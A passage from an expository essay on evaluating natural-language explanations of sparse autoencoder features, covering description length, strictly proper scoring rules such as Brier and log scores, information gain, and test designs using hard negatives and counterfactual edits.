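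Both accounts deal well with irrelevant additions. "Yale, and it's cold in London today" rules out no more schools than "Yale" does, but it is less probable, so Dorst and Mandelkern's formula ranks it lower whatever the value of J. Levi doesn't count it as a potential answer. In both accounts, whether a detail has any value depends on the question.

Neither account specifies how much probability to give up for extra detail. Dorst and Mandelkern say they have no definitive answer to what sets J, but they suggest that people tend to choose a value at which one guess clearly stands out, and that the same person may use different values for different questions. In Levi's formula, the result depends on how finely the question divides the possibilities. If it distinguished three programmes at NYU, with 4% each, there would be six complete answers, and the highest threshold for including an answer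 would fall to 17%. The boldest person would then add Stanford, even though the schools' probabilities had not changed.

These formulas are hard to apply to features. Suppose the question is which of the 10,000 windows activate the "stop" feature. Every precise explanation, read as "all and only", is then a complete answer, so "the word 'stop'" is exactly as informative as "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'". Both are also strictly false. Dorst and Mandelkern would therefore give them the same value, although one is wrong about 20 windows and the other about 300. They deliberately set aside whether some false guesses are closer to the truth than others, but scoring explanations requires an answer to that question.

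### Explanations that are hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch proposed a test that doesn't require penalizing content as such. He argued that a good explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that you can't easily adjust it to fit whatever new evidence appears. The idle clause about Haitian Creole fails this test because the label would fit the evidence equally well if the clause named Catalan instead or were deleted.

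Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, turn the idea into a formula as part of their explanatory-virtues framework, a list of qualities that should count in favour of an explanation of a neural network. They drew it up partly because two research teams had given apparently valid but incompatible explanations of a model's behaviour on the same task. The list combines Bayesian criteria with ones from Thomas Kuhn and Deutsch, and also favours explanations that appeal to general laws. They consider three qualities the most important for choosing between explanations: simplicity, success on data that nobody had when the explanation was written, and being hard to vary.

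Their definition compares an explanation E with versions that differ from it by a few edits, such as deleting or replacing a word. E is hard to vary if none of these nearby versions has a higher value of

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is a measure of the explanation's complexity. An extra condition therefore has to improve the fit by more than it adds to the complexity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the framework to methods, not to individual feature labels. They think SAEs only partly meet the criterion, because researchers can enlarge the dictionary or allow more features to be active at once without clear justification. Some features also have little effect on the model's output, which makes their activations close to free parameters.

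The definition has two weaknesses as a test for labels. It compares a label only with its neighbours, so a poor label can pass if every better one is many edits away. It also fails to catch labels such as "important words", which a reader can reinterpret to fit the activations without editing the text.

### Description length

If k(E) is the number of bits needed to write the explanation down, and the logarithm is to base 2, the formula becomes a familiar quantity with its sign reversed. The *description length* of a set of data is

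bits to state the explanation + bits to state the data, given the explanation

We can think of an explanation's score as the length of a message to somebody who has the texts but not the activations. The message gives the explanation, then corrects its mistakes about the activations. A better explanation makes the whole message shorter.

For the "stop" feature, assume that each word of a label comes from a vocabulary of 4,096 words and therefore costs 12 bits. The second part of the message has to show which windows are active. In a group of N windows of which a share p is active, this takes about

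N × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)]

bits. We apply the formula separately to the windows that the label covers and to those it doesn't cover, ignoring the few bits needed to state the shares. The table adds a version of the specific label with "in English text" at the end. This clause is idle because all 10,000 windows are in English.

| Explanation | Bits for the label | Bits left unexplained | Total |
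|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 808 | 808 |
| Vacuous: English text | 24 | 808 | 832 |
| Narrow: "stop" after "don't" | 36 | 454 | 490 |
| Broad: the word "stop" | 36 | 325 | 361 |
| Specific: "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 60 | 161 | 221 |
| Specific, with "in English text" | 96 | 161 | 257 |
| The numbers of the 100 active windows | 1,329 | 0 | 1,329 |

The specific label is 24 bits longer than the broad one but saves 164 bits of corrections, so the condition about "don't" and "won't" is worth including. The clause "in English text" adds 36 bits and saves none, so it worsens the description-length score, though it would not change F1 or correlation. The label "English text" scores slightly worse than no label.

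The list of window numbers explains every activation but still has the highest total. Even with a code that ignored its order, the list would take about 803 bits, practically the same as having no label. Shorter lists can be worthwhile. The specific label misses ten active windows, and each one that an extra phrase captures saves about 10 bits. Adding two words, such as "or 'can't'", takes 24 bits, so they must capture at least three of those windows without adding false positives.

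Unlike the formulas for guesses, description length gives credit for being nearly right, since an explanation with fewer errors needs fewer corrections. Both parts of the message are measured in bits, so the added length of a more detailed explanation can be compared directly with the corrections it saves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length instead of the number of active features to measure simplicity in SAEs gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary size and prevented unwanted splitting of features.

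But the trade-off between label length and corrections depends on the amount of data. A larger collection needs more corrections, while the label stays the same length. In a collection of 1,000 windows with the same proportions, the broad label leaves 32 bits unexplained and the specific one 16. Adding the bits for the words brings the totals to 68 and 76, so the broad label scores better. The choice of texts also matters. In the sample where half the windows are active and half are random, the broad label leaves about 20 bits unexplained and the specific one about 50, so no choice of bits per word can put them in the right order.

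A short message isn't necessarily understandable. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original file but doesn't obviously help anyone understand it. They conclude that explanations are the kind of compression that makes something easier to understand. Restricting labels to plain English partly enforces this, but also rules out some shorter codes.

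The result also depends on how we encode the labels. With 1,000 windows, the specific label scores better if words take fewer than about 8 bits each on average. An encoding that used fewer bits for common words like "after" and "or" could bring the average below that, which would change the ranking even though the feature and the labels were the same. With 10,000 windows, the specific label scores better at anything below about 82 bits per word, so the choice of encoding hardly matters for this comparison.

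The penalty for a clause that doesn't improve predictions depends on the code used to measure the explanation's length. If a language model assigned the code lengths and had learned that labels often end with "in English text", that phrase might take two bits instead of 36. A different vocabulary can also change which explanations are simple. For example, Gao and colleagues' token patterns can describe a fixed phrase briefly, but would need a very long list of phrases to describe a tone of voice.

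## What does a strictly proper scoring rule reward?

Description length measures an explanation's mistakes in bits, using the true share of active windows in each group. A scorer who has read only the explanation has to estimate those shares. If the scorer states a probability for each window, stating the probability they actually believe should give the highest expected score. Otherwise the test partly measures skill at gaming the scoring system. Weather forecasters faced this problem much earlier, and one of the rules statisticians developed for it also measures mistakes in bits.

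### Forecasts of rain

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) explains that weather forecasters might hedge, forecasting something other than what they expected, because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score best than to work out the weather. Brier's remedy was to ask for a probability of rain and take the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0.

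In Brier's example, a forecaster made ten forecasts, it rained three times, and the average penalty was 0.19. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the penalty. A forecaster who couldn't tell which days were more likely to have rain would do best by saying 30% every time, for a penalty of 0.42. Saying 20% every time, perhaps because that was the long-run average, would give 0.44. Brier wrote that a forecaster was "fooling nobody but himself" if he claimed certainty without the skill to justify it.

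Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general definition and trace the idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Let q be the probability that a forecaster believes and p the one they state. Let S(p, 1) be the score if the event happens and S(p, 0) the score if it doesn't. The forecaster expects

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

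The rule is *proper* if no statement has a higher expected score than the honest one, p = q. It is *strictly proper* if every other statement has a lower expected score.

The proof for Brier's rule takes one line. Put a minus sign in front of the squared difference, so that higher is better, and the expected score becomes

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the term (p − q)², which is zero if p = q and costs something otherwise.

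Good's rule is the *log score*, log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The natural logarithm of x is never more than x − 1, and equals it only at x = 1. So the expected advantage of stating p instead of q, in natural logarithms, is

q ln(p/q) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ (p − q) + (q − p) = 0

with equality only if p = q.

Two simpler rules are not strictly proper. A *linear* score gives p if the event happens and 1 − p if it doesn't. *Accuracy* gives 1 if the stated probability is on the right side of 50% and 0 otherwise. Suppose a scorer's own estimate is that a window containing "stop" has a 25% chance of activating the feature. The table gives the expected score for five probabilities the scorer could state, with the best score in each column in bold.

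| Stated probability | Brier | Log, in bits | Linear | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.25 | −∞ | **0.75** | **0.75** |
| 10% | −0.21 | −0.94 | 0.70 | **0.75** |
| 25% | **−0.19** | **−0.81** | 0.625 | **0.75** |
| 40% | −0.21 | −0.88 | 0.55 | **0.75** |
| 95% | −0.68 | −3.26 | 0.275 | 0.25 |

When the true chance of activity is below 50%, the linear score is best on average for a scorer who reports 0%, so it isn't proper. Accuracy is proper because the honest probability is among the best reports, but it isn't strictly proper because any other report below 50% does equally well. This matters a lot for rare features. The explanation "the word 'stop'" raises the chance of activity from 1% to 25%, but accuracy gives no credit for knowing that because "inactive" is the best answer in both cases.

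A graph of the honest forecaster's expected score, G(q), against the belief q shows whether a proper rule is strictly proper. Under a proper rule, the expected score of somebody who believes q but states p is the height at q of a straight line that touches the curve at p. If the curve bends upwards everywhere, this line is below the curve except at p, so stating anything other than q lowers the expected score. Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of this result, which goes back to McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971. For accuracy, G is V-shaped and the touching line runs along a whole arm, so all statements on the same side of 50% have the same expected score.

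### Calibration and resolution

A strictly proper rule penalizes forecasters for poor *calibration* and poor *resolution*. A forecaster is poorly calibrated if, for example, it rains on only half the days when they said 80%. Forecasts have poor resolution if they hardly differ from day to day. They may be right on average, but they don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

To separate the two, put all the windows with the same stated probability p into one group, and let o be the share of that group that turned out active. If b is the base rate, then

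average squared error = average of (p − o)² − average of (o − b)² + b(1 − b)

where the averages count every window equally. The term (p − o)² is the calibration error. The term (o − b)² is resolution, which measures how far the groups differ from the base rate. The last term depends on how rare the feature is, and the forecaster can't do anything about it.

Always stating the base rate gives perfect calibration but no resolution. A series of 85 forecasts in Brier's data had some resolution but poor calibration. Rain was more frequent when forecasters had given it a higher probability, but it rained only about half the time when they had put the chance at 80% or more. Brier suggested that they adjust their scale.

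The log score splits in the same way. Write

D(o, p) = o log₂(o/p) + (1 − o) log₂[(1 − o)/(1 − p)]

for the average number of bits lost by stating p in a group where the true share is o. A forecaster's improvement over someone who knows only the base rate is then

average of D(o, b) − average of D(o, p)

or resolution minus the cost of poor calibration.

### The gain over the base rate

We can now turn an explanation into a forecast. The scorer reads the explanation, then states a probability p that the feature is active in each window. The *information gain* for a window is

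- log₂(p ÷ b) if the feature is active
- log₂[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − b)] if it is inactive

Subtracting the base rate's score doesn't affect the incentive to be honest, because the scorer can't change that score. A correct and certain prediction gains exactly its information content in bits, and a perfect forecast of all 10,000 "stop" windows would gain 808 bits.

The table gives the totals, in bits, over all 10,000 windows for two scorers. The first is calibrated for every explanation. For the specific explanation ("stop" after "don't" or "won't"), it assigns a probability of 90% to covered windows and 0.1% to the rest. For "the word 'stop'", it assigns 25% and 0%. The second scorer assigns 95% wherever an explanation applies and 0.1% everywhere else, whichever explanation it is given.

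| Explanation | Gain if calibrated | Cost of poor calibration at 95% and 0.1% | Gain at 95% and 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific: "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 647 | 3 | 644 |
| Broad: the word "stop" | 483 | 993 | −510 |
| Narrow: "stop" after "don't" | 354 | 62 | 292 |
| Vacuous: English text | 0 | 41,987 | −41,987 |

The specific explanation scores highest in both cases, but the penalty for breadth is very different. A calibrated scorer ignores the broad explanation, "English text", which then scores 164 bits lower than the specific one. A scorer that takes "English text" literally predicts that the feature will fire almost everywhere. The broad explanation then scores 1,154 bits lower than the specific one, and the scorer would have done better with no explanation.

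The phrase "the word 'stop'" doesn't indicate that activity should be expected in one window out of four. A scorer could learn this only from experience with similar labels or from the label itself, so an explanation that states its exceptions can score better. For example, "'stop', nearly always after 'don't' or 'won't' and rarely otherwise" lets a calibrated scorer predict 90% for the 100 windows with "don't" or "won't", 3% for the other 300 windows with "stop", and 0% for the rest. This explanation gains 698 bits, more than any in the table. A yes-or-no score cannot reward the extra information.

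A strictly proper rule also lowers the score of a vague label. Given "the word 'stop', specifically in negative phrases", a scorer might think the label equally likely to cover all 400 windows with "stop" or only the 100 that also contain "don't" or "won't". For each of the other 300 windows, ten of which are active, the first reading implies a 95% chance of activity and the second 0.1%. If the scorer reports its uncertainty by giving the midpoint, about 48%, for each of the 300, the total gain is 463 bits. If it instead picks a reading at random for each of them, the expected total is 67 bits. The scorer therefore does best by reporting its uncertainty, but the vague label still gains 181 bits less than a clear one, which would have gained 644.

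### Mutual information

The calibrated gains in the table have a name in information theory. Let c record whether the explanation covers a window and y whether the feature is active there. A calibrated scorer states P(y | c), so the expected gain per window is

Σ P(c, y) × log₂[P(y | c) ÷ P(y)]

summed over the four combinations of c and y. This is the *mutual information* of c and y. *Learning to Explain* (2018) describes it as how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and uses it for a different sort of explanation, which picks out the parts of a single input that are most informative about a model's output. For the specific "stop" explanation, it comes to 0.065 bits per window, out of a possible 0.081.

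An explanation and its opposite have the same mutual information. "Windows without the word 'stop'" sorts the windows into the same two groups as "windows with the word 'stop'", so it has the same mutual information even though it is wrong about nearly every window. If someone later corrects the scorer's probabilities by fitting a separate correction for each feature, without restricting the correction's direction, the opposite label would get as many bits as the right one.

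### Why correlation is no substitute

Correlation registers direction but ignores calibration, because adding a constant to all the predictions or multiplying them by a positive number leaves it unchanged. For the broad "stop" explanation, the correlation over all windows is 0.49 whether the scorer predicts 25% and 0% or 95% and 0.1%, but the information gain is +483 bits for the first pair of predictions and −510 bits for the second. Using correlation is like using the answers to apply the best straight-line correction to the predictions before scoring them.

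This helps explain why correlation over all inputs did well in the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues. If the predictions are calibrated, the squared correlation equals the resolution term of the Brier score divided by b(1 − b), so it measures how well an explanation separates active inputs from inactive ones. For the broad explanation, both equal 0.24. But correlation can't penalize a scorer for overconfidence.

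### Betting on the explanation

Imagine a bookmaker who knows only the feature's base rate, b, and takes bets on every window. If b is 1%, a $1 bet on "active" returns $100 if the feature is active, and a $1 bet on "inactive" returns about $1.01 if it isn't. At each window, a bettor uses an explanation to estimate the probability p that the feature is active, then bets a fraction p of their whole fortune on "active" and the rest on "inactive". Their fortune is multiplied by p ÷ b if the feature is active and by (1 − p) ÷ (1 − b) if it isn't. Information gain is the base-2 logarithm of that multiplier, so the total gain is the number of times the bettor's fortune has doubled.

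In these terms, a bettor who takes each explanation literally doubles their money 644 times with the specific one and halves it 510 times with the broad one. To see why, suppose four windows contain "stop" and the feature is active in one of them. A bettor who stakes 95% on "active" each time multiplies their money by 95 once and by about 0.05 three times, which leaves about 1.2% of it. A bettor who stakes 25% finishes with almost 11 times the original amount, because that stake matches how often the label is right. The explanation "English text" gives a bettor no reason to depart from the bookmaker's probabilities, and betting at those probabilities leaves the money unchanged.

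This comes close to Popper's demand for risky predictions. The large payments are for events the bookmaker considers unlikely, and a bettor can collect them only by risking money on those events. A bettor who stakes everything on one outcome loses it all the first time that outcome fails to occur, which is why the log score for a certain but false prediction is minus infinity. The calibrated figures in the table include some probabilities of exactly 0% and 100%, which is safe only because they come from the same windows they predict. A scorer who faces new windows should avoid both extremes.

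### Brier's rule or the log score

Squared error and the log score are both strictly proper, but they can rank explanations differently. With calibrated probabilities, the specific explanation reduces the total squared error over the 10,000 windows by 80, out of a possible 99. The narrow one reduces it by 49 and the broad one by 24. Under the log score, the broad explanation comes second, with 483 bits to the narrow one's 354.

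The reason is how each rule penalizes a forecaster when something it thought very unlikely happens. The narrow explanation misses 50 active windows, each of which the scorer gave a 0.5% probability of being active. Under Brier's rule, the penalty for each miss is 0.99, hardly more than the 0.98 it would be at a stated probability of 1%. Under the log score, the penalty grows by one bit every time the stated probability halves, without limit.

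A theorem by Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery set out, shows how each rule weights different decisions. Suppose somebody acts only if the forecast probability exceeds some threshold. A proper rule for yes-or-no events amounts to a weighted sum of the losses from such decisions over all possible thresholds. Brier's rule weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives much more weight to those near 0% and 100%. The philosopher Levinstein uses the theorem to defend proper rules on practical grounds, since under some natural assumptions they measure the loss a person should expect from acting on their beliefs.

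For features active in 1% of windows or fewer, the low thresholds are often the important ones. An auditor who wants to read every transcript with at least a 2% chance of manipulation would prefer a broad label that catches all the cases to a narrow one that misses half, and the log score also ranks the broad label higher. Someone who acts only when the feature is probably active would prefer the narrow label, because the broad label's 25% chance never reaches their threshold.

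Philosophers have not settled which scoring rule to use either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two sets of conditions that single out Brier's rule and a third set that allows any additive, continuous and strictly proper rule.

### What propriety doesn't guarantee

For a given explanation and set of windows, a strictly proper scoring rule gives the scorer its best expected score only when it reports its actual probabilities. The rule doesn't ensure that the more specific of two explanations scores higher.

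The clearest failure comes from the choice of windows. If half are active and half are random inactive ones, a calibrated scorer gains 0.90 bits per window from the broad explanation, "the word 'stop'", and 0.75 from the specific one. The log score is still strictly proper here. The broad explanation scores higher because it is more useful for telling active windows from random inactive ones, only 3% of which contain the word. It would lose that advantage if the test used hard negatives, such as inactive windows that contain "stop".

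Gains for different features are also hard to compare. Over 10,000 windows, a feature active in 0.1% of them offers at most 114 bits, while one active in 1% offers up to 808. Dividing each gain by its maximum would put the gains on a common scale, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For Brier's rule, the benefit of hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, so the problem is probably minor for tests with thousands of windows.

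Forecasts of only whether a feature is active also ignore how strongly it activates, so a log score for them would miss differences in strength, as did the yes-or-no scores that Zhang and Wang tested. Other strictly proper rules score forecasts over a whole range of values. One is the *continuous ranked probability score*, for which the forecaster gives the probability that the activation is below each possible level. The score adds up the Brier penalties over all levels. It gives credit for being close, and if the forecaster names a single value with certainty, it equals the absolute error.

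The gain depends on the scorer as well as the explanation, because a weak scorer may misapply a good label and a strong one may guess from the texts alone which of them are active. Chen found that counting the marked tokens in stored fuzzing runs gave a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the explanations, so a gain should have to beat other baselines besides the base rate.

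### Philosophers' objections

Some philosophers use strictly proper scoring rules to measure how good a person's beliefs are. Critics think the rules sometimes get this wrong, and their examples are relevant to what we should want from a score for explanations.

Fallis and Lewis (2016) argue against Brier's rule with an example in which an experiment rules out a false hypothesis. Dunn (2018) presents their argument in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*. Someone assigns three hypotheses probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the first is true. The experiment eliminates the third, and the probabilities become 1/3, 2/3 and 0. The person has learned something true and is now more confident in the true hypothesis. Yet the Brier penalty, summed over the three hypotheses, rises from 0.875 to 0.889, because the false second hypothesis now has a probability of 2/3. The log score, which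 depends only on the probability of the true hypothesis, improves by 0.42 bits.

Dunn replies that eliminating a falsehood can leave people worse off. In his example, the statements A, B and C are all true. Somebody believes A to degree 0.2 and each of B and C to degree 0.81, mostly because they give a probability of 0.8 to the hypothesis that B and C are true and A is false. They then learn that A is true, which eliminates this hypothesis. Most of their confidence moves to the hypothesis that only A is true, and their confidence in B and in C falls to about 0.03. Dunn considers this a change for the worse, and their Brier score also gets worse. Their log score for the set of hypotheses improves, because the probability they give to all three statements being true rises from 0.003 to 0.016. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, also calls the conclusions of Fallis and Lewis somewhat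 hasty.

The objection can't arise for a single window, because there are only two possibilities and ruling out the false one makes the true one certain. It could arise if scorers chose between several activation levels. Over many windows, a true clue may still mislead. If a new clause in a label is right about one window but makes the predictions for 50 others worse, the total gain will usually drop. That seems right, because people will use the explanation for all of the windows.

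Another objection, from Oddie's *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, is that propriety is incompatible with Proximity, a principle about closeness to the truth. Suppose it will be hot and rainy tomorrow, and a forecaster divides their confidence equally among the three false possibilities. According to Proximity, moving all of it to "hot and dry" should not make them less accurate, because "hot and dry" is right about the heat and is as close to the truth as any of the three.

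*Accuracy and Verisimilitude* (Schoenfield 2022) gives an example that suggests why strict propriety conflicts with extra credit for near misses. Someone's evidence supports a 90% chance that the solar system has eight planets and a 10% chance that it has one. If the score gave extra credit for near misses, they might score better by moving the 10% to seven planets, although their evidence rules out seven. They would then be reporting something they don't believe, which a proper rule is supposed to prevent.

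Dunn and Schoenfield both reject Proximity. Dunn argues that putting all one's confidence in a single falsehood is a serious mistake in itself, even if the falsehood is close to the truth. Schoenfield proposes a weaker requirement. If two people's beliefs differ only in that the probabilities of two possibilities are swapped, the person who gives the larger probability to the possibility farther from the truth should score worse. A version of Brier's rule meets this requirement under certain conditions.

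The most useful part of this debate for scoring explanations is Dunn's proposal to add up proper scores for individual statements, with larger weights for the statements people care about. Total information gain is a score of this kind, with one statement for each window ("the feature is active here"). It can therefore treat an explanation that is wrong about 20 windows as closer to the truth than one that is wrong about 300, which Dorst and Mandelkern's formula for guesses could not do. The choice of test windows sets the weights. In the half-active sample, each active window in the collection counts 99 times as much as each inactive one, and that ratio doesn't have to reflect what anyone cares about.

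### Published pipelines

Researchers do not appear to have scored feature explanations this way. Paulo and colleagues suggest that detection and fuzzing could use the scorer model's probabilities for its answers, but they calculate the scores they report for these methods from yes-or-no answers. Their surprisal score uses log probabilities, but of the text rather than the feature's activity, and it keeps only the resulting ranking of the texts.

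Newer pipelines use other measures. *SAEExplainer* counts an explanation as faithful if texts written from it activate the feature more strongly, on average, than neutral texts do. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports a simulator score for new explanations and a judge's rating of their similarity to existing labels. The existing labels got only 43 out of 100 on the simulator score, and some of the new explanations scored higher, so similarity to those labels is a doubtful target.

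The closest case scores explanations of a model's answers rather than its features. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of yes-or-no questions on 12 safety-related topics, such as power seeking and sycophancy. GPT-4 was given ten earlier questions with a model's answers and explanations of them, then predicted the probability that the model would say yes to a new question. The penalty was strictly proper because it measured how far, on average, GPT-4's log score fell below that of a perfect forecast.

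None of the four kinds of explanation tested reliably helped. For one model, the average penalty was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them. For the other, it was 0.08 without explanations and between 0.08 and 0.10 with them. Results were broadly similar for ten human predictors on a subset of the questions.

To check that GPT-4 could use a good explanation, Mills and colleagues replaced the model with a simple, known formula. The penalty was 0.54 with no explanation. It fell to 0.30 with an explanation they call vague and imprecise, which gave which variables mattered more and in which direction, and to 0.16 with the exact weights. So a strictly proper score did rank the exact explanation above the vague one, at least in this artificial setting. The vague explanation's share of the exact one's improvement depends on the baseline. Compared with no explanation, the share is 63%.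 But GPT-4 without an explanation did worse than a constant forecast of the average answer, which had a penalty of 0.41. Compared with that forecast, the share is 44%.

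## How can a test be built that a vague explanation fails?

Even a strictly proper score favours "the word 'stop'" over a more specific explanation if hardly any inactive window in the test contains the word. The test needs items that a bad explanation gets wrong. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test of a claim *severe* if the claim would probably fail were it false. Passing a severe test is good evidence for a claim, but passing a test it would have passed even if false is hardly any. Mayo's definition concerns how reliably the test catches errors, whereas Popper wanted claims to be bold.

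We can judge a test item by how likely it is to expose an error in the explanation. The claim that the "stop" feature fires on every window containing the word "stop" is false for 300 of the 400 windows that contain it. A random inactive window has a 3% chance of containing the word and exposing the error. With 100 random inactive windows, there is a 95% chance that at least one exposes it, but the expected three false positives lower balanced accuracy by only 0.015. An inactive window chosen because it contains "stop" exposes the error every time.

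How severe a test is depends on which error we want to catch. Random inactive windows are a severe test of "English text", because that explanation wrongly predicts that the feature fires on all of them. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" has a different fault, which is that it is too narrow. The feature fires on every window this explanation covers, so no inactive window can reveal the fault, and the test needs active windows without "don't".

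### Hard negatives

For the "stop" feature, the obvious hard negatives are the 300 inactive windows that contain the word. The table gives the balanced accuracy of five explanations with three choices of inactive windows. The figures for the vague explanation, "the word 'stop', specifically in negative phrases", are based on the assumption that the scorer always accepts "stop" after "don't" or "won't" and has a 50% chance of accepting each of the other 300 windows with "stop".

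| Explanation | Random inactive windows | Inactive windows with "stop" | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific: "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Vague: "stop", specifically in negative phrases | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Broad: the word "stop" | 0.985 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Narrow: "stop" after "don't" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Vacuous: English text | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the inactive windows are chosen at random, the broad and vague explanations both score higher than the specific one. When they are hard negatives, the broad explanation's score falls to chance because the scorer accepts every window in the test. The specific explanation's score drops by less than 0.02, since the scorer wrongly accepts only ten of the 300 hard negatives. The vague explanation's score drops by 0.25 because the scorer now wrongly accepts about half of the inactive windows.

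A test with only hard negatives is too strict, however. It gives "the word 'stop'" the same score as "English text", although the first raises the chance that the feature is active from 1% to 25% and the second doesn't raise it at all. Mixing in random windows gives the first explanation a higher score.

### Where to find them

Searching for the word "stop" works only if we already know roughly what the feature does. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) proposed choosing negative sentences by their similarity, because machine-written explanations tended to be too broad. These close negatives refuted explanations more effectively and exposed biases in existing methods. The paper also improved the explanations by dividing each one into components and refining it step by step.

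Many similarity measures mainly capture topic, so the inactive text closest to "please don't stop the music" might be "keep the music playing". That text doesn't contain "stop", so the broad explanation would handle it correctly. In 2024, EleutherAI suggested comparing texts with the explanation instead of with each other. A search for texts that match "the word 'stop'" would find the texts this explanation wrongly covers.

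But the scores are not comparable if each explanation is tested on its own worst cases. The specific explanation's worst cases are the ten inactive windows with "won't stop". If these were the only inactive windows in its test, its balanced accuracy would be 0.45, which is below chance. A fair comparison pools the negatives found for all the candidate explanations and tests every candidate on the whole pool.

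EleutherAI also tried texts that activate neighbouring features. An SAE's decoder has a list of numbers for each feature, called its direction, which it adds to the copy when the feature is active. Two features are neighbours if their directions are similar. If a neighbour of the "stop" feature fires on "bus stop", its texts make good hard negatives. EleutherAI's method did not fully account for texts that activate both features, so the team put the results in an appendix. Discarding texts that activate the feature under test would solve that problem. It is harder to avoid the problem that a larger SAE tends to contain closer neighbours, which would make the test harder for the same label of the same feature. Neighbours are therefore a poor source of negatives for comparing SAEs of different sizes.

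A test can make small edits to a text and check whether the feature responds as its label predicts. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested features of the model Llama 3.1 8B on short phrases. One feature had the label "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It fired on words after "cup of" or "drank", including in "cup of poison" and "drank poison", but not on "coffee" alone. The label therefore fits a text that doesn't activate the feature and misses some that do. Another feature, with a label about coffee and its origins, fired on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". This result is evidence for the label because the label could easily have failed the test.

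EleutherAI suggested automating such edits, for example by replacing active tokens with synonyms on which the feature doesn't fire. If the explanation still covers the edited text, it is too broad. A language model could also rewrite the surrounding words to test whether the explanation describes the context correctly.

An explainer can use hard negatives too. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), a method for labelling neurons in image models, a vision-language model sees one grid of images that strongly activate the neuron and another of similar images that activate it only weakly. It describes what the first grid has and the second lacks, which leads to more specific labels. A fair test of these labels needs new images, because the model wrote the labels to fit the images it saw.

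### Correcting for the base rate

Hard negatives are much more common in such a test than in ordinary text. In the "stop" collection, only 3% of inactive windows contain the word, but in the mixed test above about half do. If that test has equal numbers of active and inactive windows, the broad explanation's precision is about 66%, compared with 25% in the full collection. Correcting only for the 1% base rate would lower the figure to about 2%, because that correction treats hard negatives as equally common among inactive windows in the test and in the full collection. Choosing windows this way also distorts other scores calculated from the sample, including the log score.

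To remove the distortion, we can sample each kind of inactive window separately and weight the results. Suppose a scorer reads 100 inactive windows with "stop" and 100 without. The estimated number of false positives in the whole collection is then

300 × share of windows with "stop" covered + 9,600 × share of windows without "stop" covered

The broad explanation covers all of the first group and none of the second, so the estimate is 300 false positives whichever windows are sampled, and the estimated precision is the correct 25%. For the specific explanation, we expect about three false positives among the 100 hard negatives. The estimated precision is 97% if there is only one and 83% if there are six, compared with the true 90%.

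With 100 random inactive windows instead, there is a 90% chance that the specific explanation covers none of them, which makes its precision look perfect. If it covers just one, the estimate drops to 48%. Hard negatives therefore make the test more severe and the estimate more accurate, provided we know how common they are. We can count inactive windows that contain a given word or have a similarity above some cut-off. We can't do this for texts that a model makes up, because they don't come from the collection. We can use those texts to refute an explanation, but not to estimate its precision on natural text.

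### Counterexamples written by a model

In 2024, EleutherAI had doubts about asking models for counterexamples, because they were not good at writing texts that almost contain a concept. Running each text through the network and keeping only those that work gets around this weakness. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, used the idea to test claims that certain SAE features represent reasoning. (The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*)

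Researchers had found these features by comparing activations on step-by-step reasoning with activations on other text. This comparison has the same weakness as detection with random negatives. Words such as "wait" and "let" are more common in step-by-step reasoning, so a feature that responds only to those words would show the same difference.

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect such features. In their simplified model, the network's state on a reasoning text has two parts. One lies along a single direction and stands for a recurring cue, such as the word "wait". The other spreads at random over m further directions and stands for the many ways to express the same reasoning. Let b² be the expected size of the second part, measured as a sum of squares. An idealised SAE with penalty strength λ removes every component smaller than λ/2. The cue is a single component and survives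 if it is large enough, but the rest consists of many small ones. On average, the SAE keeps no more than this share of the second part:

√(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) ÷ u, where u = λ√m ÷ (2b)

If λ equals b, the limit is 48% for four directions, 5% for 16 and less than 0.01% for 64. The theory assumes a perfect dictionary and does not account for how SAEs learn, so it shows only why a feature might track the cue instead of the reasoning.

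The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each, Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features whose peak activations differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. They then took a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature, or short phrases containing them, and inserted them into the ordinary text. A feature that represented reasoning should not have activated on these words alone.

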